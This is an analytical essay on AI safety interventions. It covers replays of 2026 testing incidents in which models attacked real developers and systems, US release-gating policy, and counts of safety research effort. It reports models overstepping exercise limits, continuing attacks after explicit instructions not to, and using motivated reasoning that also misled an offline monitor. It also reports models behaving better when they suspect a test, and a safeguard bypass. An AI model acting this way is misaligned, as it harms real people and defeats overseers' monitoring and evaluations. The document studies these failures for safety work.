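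Whether a model discounted evidence that it was acting on a real system mattered in some incidents and not in others. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning. In replays, hints that the internet was real didn't change what the model did, but a line stating that it had reached a live host on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated site to upload to instead.

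Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company, but it wrongly assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. The incident depended on that mistake. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it about two thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only viewed pages or data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

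The nearest test of whether a better-behaved model would have prevented an incident is to replay it and let a different model take over partway through, since nobody can remove only the original model's recklessness. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it held back on the next step in about 23% of replays, compared with 100% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and about 85% for Claude Mythos 5.1. On the research model's incident, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. Better-behaved models would probably have prevented some of these incidents, but newer models don't always behave better.

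Some of the incidents had other contributing causes that would have been easy to remove. Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, and in every replay the model gave up within four steps of finding that its target was gone. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 might not have happened if the exit command had worked.

### Why a gate on release would not have helped

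Anthropic's four incidents happened during the kind of testing it regularly runs before release. The research model was internal, and the Opus 4.6 version was still in development. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had probably not been released either when their incidents occurred. A rule about release wouldn't have applied, as with internal use in the earlier four-pathway example.

AISI's test came later. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says it was available only through an invitation-only programme. Withholding the model from customers wouldn't have stopped AISI from testing it, because AISI had special access as a trusted tester and could get the model without classifiers. A gate could have helped indirectly, by forcing Anthropic to retrain the model before AISI received it.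 But someone would have had to spot the problem first, and Anthropic says its own pre-release audits didn't indicate misalignment this severe.

Gating can even add to this risk, because making release depend on tests of dangerous abilities will lead to more such tests. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### What the replays found

Järviniemi and colleagues reran the AISI incident with simulated tools, so the models couldn't affect anyone outside. They started from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced the record of its work with a summary, as agents commonly do to keep track of long tasks. They then added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran nine versions with different numbers of statements,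 25 times each.

Adding more statements to the summary did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, but it did change the model's answers to direct questions. With about four statements added, the model said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

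This is why the table has "probably not" for AISI's test, although a single clear statement worked in the PyPI incident. The two cases may differ because a model becomes harder to stop once it has committed to a plan. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

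Mythos 5 also argued badly when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, though many human programmers have such files. Sometimes it treated the 2026 date the same way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning" to complete its task.

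Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models tested this way often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three clearly acted against their own answers.

### Why improvement is hard to measure

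AISI and Anthropic each built a larger set of simulated exercises to find out how common this behaviour is. AISI counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
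|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both sets of figures show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they differ on how much of the problem is left, partly because they count different things. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so its figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give. OpenAI's models got worse on AISI's exercises, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

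The newer Claude models also said more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 said this in only 2% of AISI's runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks at some fixed rate:

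measured attack rate = (1 − share of runs recognised as tests) × attack rate in the other runs

These estimates assume that the rate is zero in runs a model recognises as tests. Mythos 5 recognised 2% of runs, so its measured rate of 60% implies a rate of about 61% in the rest. A newer model with a measured rate of 1% would have a rate of 2% in unrecognised runs if it recognised half of all runs as tests, 10% if it recognised 90%, and 50% if it recognised 98%. The measured drop from 60% to 1% is almost six halvings, but if the newer model recognised 90% of runs, the drop in unrecognised runs would be from 61% to 10%, which is fewer than three.

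Researchers can't work out the recognition rate from what models write and correct for it, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned the idea unprompted.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can instead push the measured rate up. In all the runs where Anthropic's models did something severely harmful, their reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. Some of these models might have held back if they had believed it was real. AISI still recommends counting bad behaviour in simulations as evidence of misalignment, because models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. They did so in these incidents, and OpenAI found that its models expressed a belief that they were in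 a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from everyday use.

A low attack rate can also mean that a model lacked the skill to attack. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. Models that hold back for Opus 5's reasons are much more likely to keep doing so as they become more capable.

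### Fixing a configuration and changing a disposition

The easiest way to prevent similar incidents is probably to fix the test environment. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents, and that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in those tests. The main drawback is some loss of realism, since a human attacker would be online.

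The drawbacks of changing a model's disposition are harder to determine. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found one decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version trained without these tasks because staff found it much more usable and the two scored about the same on alignment tests.

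Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a broader set of such tasks to a copy of the model from partway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic had left the tasks out partly to avoid a safety tax, because they seemed to make the model lazier. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness, so the tax may have been smaller than it seemed.

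Isolation has to be configured correctly in every environment, however, whereas a better disposition stays with the model wherever it is used. If a company uses 1,000 test environments and each has a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental internet connection, the chance that at least one is online is about 63%. Outside testing, many agents can't be isolated because they need the internet to do their work. Removing internet access would have prevented all of these incidents (an attributable fraction of 100%), but it would do much less for a funder worried about agents in everyday use.

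### From near-misses to catastrophe

These incidents are stronger evidence about particular safeguards than about the probability of a catastrophe. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, but those runs combined hard or misconfigured tasks, open internet access and no classifiers, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. The lack of serious harm is also weak evidence that the defences are good. AISI says that several cases came close to serious harm and that avoiding it depended on a person being vigilant.

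Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing any goal except finishing the exercise. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a capable model can do harm through recklessness, but little evidence about the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes. In the three-layer model of defence, prevention failed on a small scale. The incidents hardly test whether people could contain a much larger attack, and they don't test resilience at all.

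The finding most relevant to larger risks may be that one fault can defeat two safeguards. The biased reasoning that let Mythos 5 continue its attack in the PyPI incident would also have hidden the attack from Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews a model's work after the fact. The monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

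Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had noticed the harm and described it. The two kinds of monitor have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If this continues, oversight will prevent a smaller share of the risk even if spending on it does not fall. Suppose that monitoring now stops 80% of the dangerous actions that get past every other safeguard, and that this falls to 40% as models change. The failure rate would triple, from 20% to 60%, and so would the risk on every pathway where monitoring is the last defence. Returning to 20% would take more than one and a half halvings. A programme that keeps oversight as reliable as it is today could therefore be very valuable, although a funder who compared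 failure rates before and after would see no improvement.

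## The United States' control over model releases in 2026

A rule about releases would have done little to prevent the testing incidents of 2026. During the same months, the United States government began to control releases despite its stated policy against doing so. The episode is a real example of a release gate that can be examined step by step.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

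On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a first group of outside users chosen with the government's help. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a site about law and national security. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

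A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

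The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

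Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, which it had been previewing to the government for about a month. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it didn't expect to need government approval for each customer. On June 26 it released the model to about 20 approved companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then did more testing, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

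### Is this licensing?

The White House denies that companies need government permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide the timing and scope of releases.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagrees. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare, he calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He makes the case at greater length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step created a licence. After what happened to Anthropic, every developer also knows what might happen if it refuses. The Foundation for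 American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by June 26.

OpenAI's behaviour supports Conner. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them and shouldn't become the long-term default. It still complied, describing compliance as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. A company might describe applying for a licence in the same way, but two cases within a month don't show what would happen to a developer that refused.

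The White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, and on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one record as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers who join may still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, the framework could end the kind of access that let Britain's AISI discover Mythos 5's behaviour in July.

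### What a gate needs to block a catastrophe

Whatever its legal status, a gate prevents a catastrophe only if five conditions hold:

1. The gate covers the dangerous model.
2. A test reveals the danger.
3. The result crosses a threshold at which officials will act.
4. Officials have the power to refuse or reverse the release.
5. The same harm can't happen by a way round the gate.

The chance that the gate works is the product of the five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If they are 80%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 70%, the gate has only a 24% chance of working. Perfecting the test, the weakest step, would raise that chance to 40%, reducing the chance of failure from 76% to 60%. Fixing any one step would not halve the chance of failure, so a funder who wants to halve it has to pay for work on several steps.

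The executive order covers models based on their hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons, or unusually inclined to deceive its developers, would be covered only if it could also hack well. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so this gap may matter less than it seems. Keeping the threshold classified makes it hard for developers to train a model to stay just below it. But the framework is voluntary on paper, so a developer has to come forward, and one that has never seen the rules may not know that it should.

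Testing was the weak point in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Three days after the launch, the government acted on a bypass that the testers had either missed or not considered serious. OpenAI likewise cautioned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

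A test can also measure the wrong thing. CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale after CAISI tested it. Within weeks, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both attacked real people or organisations during AISI's exercises. Those exercises ran without the usual classifiers, so they don't contradict CAISI's finding, but they show that testing whether criminals can misuse a model may reveal little about what the model will do by itself. A model that recognises a test can also pass it without being safe.

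Nobody had agreed on a threshold for a serious bypass. Anthropic argued that stopping models over a finding this narrow would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has since begun drafting a scale that rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion resembles a sequential attributable fraction, because withdrawing one model removes hardly any of the remaining risk if models already on sale can do the same thing. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass behind the June withdrawal would have scored very low on this measure.

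The United States had the power to refuse a release, but its legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

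The order to Anthropic also cut off more users than its terms required. It applied to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' nationality might have been able to keep serving all its American users.

### Ways round a release gate

The first way around this control is for the developer to use the model internally. Under the executive order, the 30 days of access come before a release to trusted partners, so a company could run a model internally for months without triggering them. Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but they don't have to. In the earlier four-pathway example, internal use accounted for 20% of the risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, calls for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal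 deployments, which are both closer to oversight than to gating.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration. American officials can't refuse a release in Beijing, and a published model is nearly impossible to recall anywhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls help only at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating such models, even when the developers are American.

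Some harm also builds up after approval, as users find new bypasses and connect a model to tools that nobody tested it with. The June withdrawal shows that a government can reverse a release when the model runs on the developer's computers. Withdrawing a model couldn't reverse a gradual loss of human influence, the remaining 10% in the example, because no single release causes that loss and each model might deserve its approval.

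In the four-pathway example, perfect gating would remove 70% of the risk compared with no gating, and gating that works 24% of the time would remove about 17%. The less reliable gate could still be worthwhile if it cost little.

### What the gate costs

The benefits of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached users 19 and 13 days late, respectively. Some of those users were defenders who would have used the models to find and fix vulnerabilities, so the delays may have left some systems exposed for longer. Anthropic's new classifier also has a lasting drawback, because it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming in order to block a technique that Anthropic considers minor.

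A few weeks of lost sales matter more in the AI industry than in most. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. By that measure, Fable 5's suspension took up at least a fifth of the time Anthropic had before a newer model would have replaced it, and GPT-5.6's limited preview took up at least a seventh of OpenAI's.

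Delaying a model's release helps its developer's competitors. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week GPT-5.6 went public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The risk consultancy RANE warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. As long as delays last only weeks, they probably threaten American sales more than America's technical lead, because a developer waiting for approval can still use the model internally to build the next one. That internal access also means the controls offer only weak protection against internal misuse.

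The effects of government discretion are harder to estimate. Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the Anthropic controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that secrecy makes it impossible to tell a security decision from a reprisal. He imagines officials naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other.

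Secret rules also favour companies that have already seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. On the day the order was signed, the ICLE, a law and economics centre that supported much of it, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could come to favour incumbents and give later administrations leverage over developers. Publishing the rules would reduce both problems without weakening the review much, because the benchmark could stay classified.

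### Anthropic's bill

When Anthropic lost its models in June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which showed what the company had in mind. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

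This would have prevented the June withdrawal, if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. A judge would be unlikely to conclude that a technique threatened imminent catastrophe if it worked equally well on older models. Officials would have to give reasons, and a company on bad terms with the administration could appeal before losing its product.

The same standard would make the gate much weaker against the risks it is meant to stop. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next two years. Most people would want to stop that release, but 2% over two years is hard to call imminent. Evidence of misalignment usually points to this kind of risk. Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations revealed more about the model than Amazon's bypass did, but they did little damage and probably wouldn't have met the standard either.

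Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, so a developer could look for a lenient one, which would make the gate less reliable. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. That addresses the complaint about state laws but does not change the standard of proof.

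Conner's proposal falls between the June letter and the bill. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. For catastrophic risks, restricting a model first and reviewing the decision afterwards seems better. A mistaken pause of a few weeks is expensive but reversible, while a mistaken release may not be reversible, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a short pause than for a long one. The proposal's success would depend on how quickly the courts act, since an unjustified pause could otherwise last for most of a model's commercial life.

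### When delay is worth more than refusal

Requiring models to pass a test before release can reduce risk even if no model is ever refused, because safeguards improve somewhat during the delay. Unlike refusal, the delay applies to every model, including dangerous ones that the test misses.

How much better depends on what people do with the time. If the safeguards that matter after release fail half as often after each halving time, then:

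share of risk removed = 1 − 2^(−delay ÷ halving time)

The table applies this to three delays. The halving times are invented, and the calculation assumes that a delay changes when people use the model but not how long they use it.

| Delay | No useful work | Failures halve every year | Failures halve every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 days, the order's limit | 0% | 6% | 21% |
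| 90 days, as in the draft order | 0% | 16% | 50% |

A gate that blocks one in 20 dangerous models removes 5% of the risk from released models. If safeguards improve at the slower rate, a 30-day wait removes slightly more than that, and a 90-day wait about three times as much. If nobody uses the time, the wait only postpones the harm.

The table overstates the benefit of delay in one respect. Anthropic and OpenAI can update a model's safeguards after its release, so some of the work done during a pause would have reached users a little later anyway, and the pause protects them only in the meantime. Delay is far more valuable for open-weight models, because a fix made after publication may never reach the copies people have already downloaded. But the American gate has the least control over these models.

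Anthropic and OpenAI both used their weeks in 2026, but it is hard to say how much risk they removed. Anthropic's classifier cut the success of one technique by more than six halvings, but that technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. The shared scale for bypasses and the promise of earlier government access to models and their safeguards may be worth more in the long run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Outsiders don't know what those changes were, so they can't tell whether they justified 13 days or whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

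The executive order uses the delay more directly against hacking. Trusted partners get a model before attackers do, and a new clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. If a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's infrastructure and defenders can fix 20 a day, they could fix 260 with 13 days of exclusive access and 600 with 30 days. Doubling the number of people writing patches would help about as much as doubling the delay, without holding the model back any longer. A head start of a few weeks offers less protection against a misaligned model, since there is no list of flaws to work through.

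Gating therefore violates the allocation rule's assumption that spending on one safeguard leaves the others unchanged. In the table, speeding up the work from one halving a year to one every 90 days makes a 30-day delay almost four times as valuable. A funder who expects the government to keep delaying releases has an extra reason to fund oversight research, patching and better tests, and might get more from these than from lobbying for a longer delay. Relatively few safety papers deal with evaluations or policy, so some early gains in those areas may still be cheap.

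## Where AI safety research effort goes

Nobody keeps a full account of how much work goes into each safeguard. The most detailed public record is a July 2026 count of conference papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and classes 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Safety's share of accepted papers in those years was 0.3%, 1.5% and 8.3%. About three quarters of all safety papers date from the last two years.

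### How the count works

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning on each safety paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case.

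The boundaries between the classes are vague. A paper on why models state falsehoods could reasonably go under safety or truthfulness. Even a low error rate also matters, because safety papers are rare. If the model wrongly labelled one in 100 of the other papers as safety, it would add about 530 papers to the safety count, nearly a quarter of the reported total.

Papers also count the same regardless of how relevant they are to catastrophe. The team wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly.

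### Papers for each intervention

The team did not sort the subfields by the kind of safeguard they serve. The grouping in this table is ours.

| Group | Subfields | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Oversight | Scalable oversight (164), monitoring (53), control (9) | 226 | 10% |
| Deployment gating | Dangerous-capability evaluations (55), policy and governance (26) | 81 | 3% |
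| More than one | Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Not assigned | Adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199), seven smaller subfields (124) | 907 | 39% |

Control is research on keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability could help developers train a model, help monitors catch misbehavior, or help testers decide whether a model is fit for release, so it doesn't belong to any one intervention.

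On these figures, alignment research has more than five times as many papers as gating, but the gap depends on how the last row is classified. Developers do much of their red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) before release, and counting it as gating would bring gating to 367 papers. Safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests fit the definition of oversight, and adding them would bring oversight to 425. Alignment has 457, so the three interventions would then look about equally crowded.

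The totals since 2019 also combine old work with new. Adversarial robustness, which aims to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Researchers did almost no work on monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations in the early years, so the totals for those two subfields are a poor measure of the current pace of research.

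### Work that never becomes a conference paper

Machine learning conferences mainly publish new methods and experiments. People who work on policy write reports, legal articles and draft bills, which would rarely be submitted to these conferences or accepted by them. AI companies publish some of their safety work on their own websites and keep some of it private. Anthropic and AISI published their investigations of the 2026 testing incidents as their own reports, which would not appear in a count like this. Across all the years, Anthropic researchers appear on only 51 of the papers and OpenAI researchers on 74.

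Counting staff instead of papers gives a different distribution of effort. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time staff at each. Its totals are about 600 people on technical work and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Some of its categories are close enough to the paper count's subfields to compare. The staff figures below are sums of its entries.

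| Field | Papers, 2019–2026 | Staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 122 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 100 |
| Control | 9 | 11 |
| Policy, governance and other non-technical work | 26 | 489 |

Evaluations look neglected when measured by papers but fairly well staffed, with half of the 100 evaluators at AISI. Policy has about 1% of the papers but over two fifths of the staff. Control has a very small share of both papers and staff, which is much better evidence of neglect than either number alone.

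The staff figures are rough. Their compiler found organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, and guessed what fraction of staff at the non-technical ones worked on safety. Apart Research appears in the table twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Readers objected that the list omits university researchers, Chinese institutes, and people who do safety work without calling it that.

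The list probably also misses many people inside AI companies. It gives OpenAI 15 technical and 10 governance staff. Six months later, Olson (2026) put the number at about 200 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their workforce, with two or three at xAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff eightfold in six months, so most of the difference must come from different definitions of safety staff.

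### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder in the field. According to its publication *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

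When a field grows this fast, any estimate of how neglected it is goes out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, nearly as much as it committed to the whole portfolio in 2024. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which accounts for 10 of the 11 control staff in the 2025 list. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), that grant would pay for 70 people. A funder who chose control in late 2026 because it had 11 staff would be relying on a count that would soon be far too low.

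Published totals don't divide funding among alignment, oversight and gating, so they can't show which of the three is short of money. They suggest that the field as a whole lacks people more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. The post is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the shortage. If it is even roughly right, though, neglectedness has to be estimated separately for each resource. An extra million dollars might go unspent until someone has time to vet projects, while an extra year of an experienced grantmaker's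 time could release many millions.

### What a small field proves

The usual argument for working in a neglected field relies on diminishing returns. If returns were logarithmic, as in the example of the three defence layers, and the three interventions were equally tractable, then under the table's grouping another oversight paper would cut oversight failures by twice the percentage that another alignment paper would cut alignment failures. Another gating paper would cut gating failures by more than five times the percentage for alignment.

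Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, makes a version of this argument without the arithmetic. Aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar, and some basic problems are still nobody's responsibility. The 2026 testing incidents support this, since Anthropic investigated its own models and few outside groups could have done the work. The first competent team to take on a missing function may well achieve a lot.

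A field may also be small because people tried it and got stuck. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, has 27 papers in the count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on it for years, but according to the staff list, the institute's technical programme ended in 2024 and its advocacy work began the same year. The paper count alone can't show whether agent foundations is an open opportunity or a problem on which a few more researchers would make no visible progress.

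Other fields need authority more than research. Further papers on evaluations, for example, wouldn't give officials the power to refuse a release. Michael Dickens reached a similar view in a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He recommends policy advocacy over technical and policy research, mainly because so few people do it. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates.

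Dickens admits that he did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into each area. His main evidence that advocacy can succeed is that the American public favours regulating AI, and that a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. He describes regulation as unpopular with Congress and the Trump administration, but the administration has since imposed controls on model releases, which suggests that political conditions can change faster than a field can grow.

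He takes seriously the objection that advocacy can backfire, and thinks some past advocacy did, by persuading people that AI was important enough to build. His research found that peaceful protests raised public support. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm, but says that he has no direct evidence for this and that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default.

Advocacy also has opponents. Dickens thinks AI companies spend most of their policy money arguing against safety regulation. The usual measure of neglectedness leaves out this spending because it counts only work in favour of a goal. Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent for and against it. Supporters have spent $10 million and are considering spending another $10 million.

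| Opponents' spending | Chance of failure now | Chance after another $10 million | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| $100 million | 91% | 83% | 8% |

The supporters' side is equally small in both rows, but the same money achieves four times as much in the first. Real politics is less mechanical, since a good argument or a public scandal can matter more than money. But a funder attracted to policy work because few people do it should also ask how many people work against it.

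Neglectedness is still useful for choosing between two projects that look equally likely to succeed, since the one with fewer people already on it is usually the better choice. But the size of a field is not evidence that success is likely. That evidence has to come from something else, such as recent progress, a specific task that nobody has done, or practitioners who can say what they would do with more help.

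### Is societal resilience the most neglected defence?

Alignment, oversight and gating all act on AI systems or on access to them. Another option is to make society better able to withstand harm from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for this. It pointed out that many existing approaches focus on finding dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build models or make them available.

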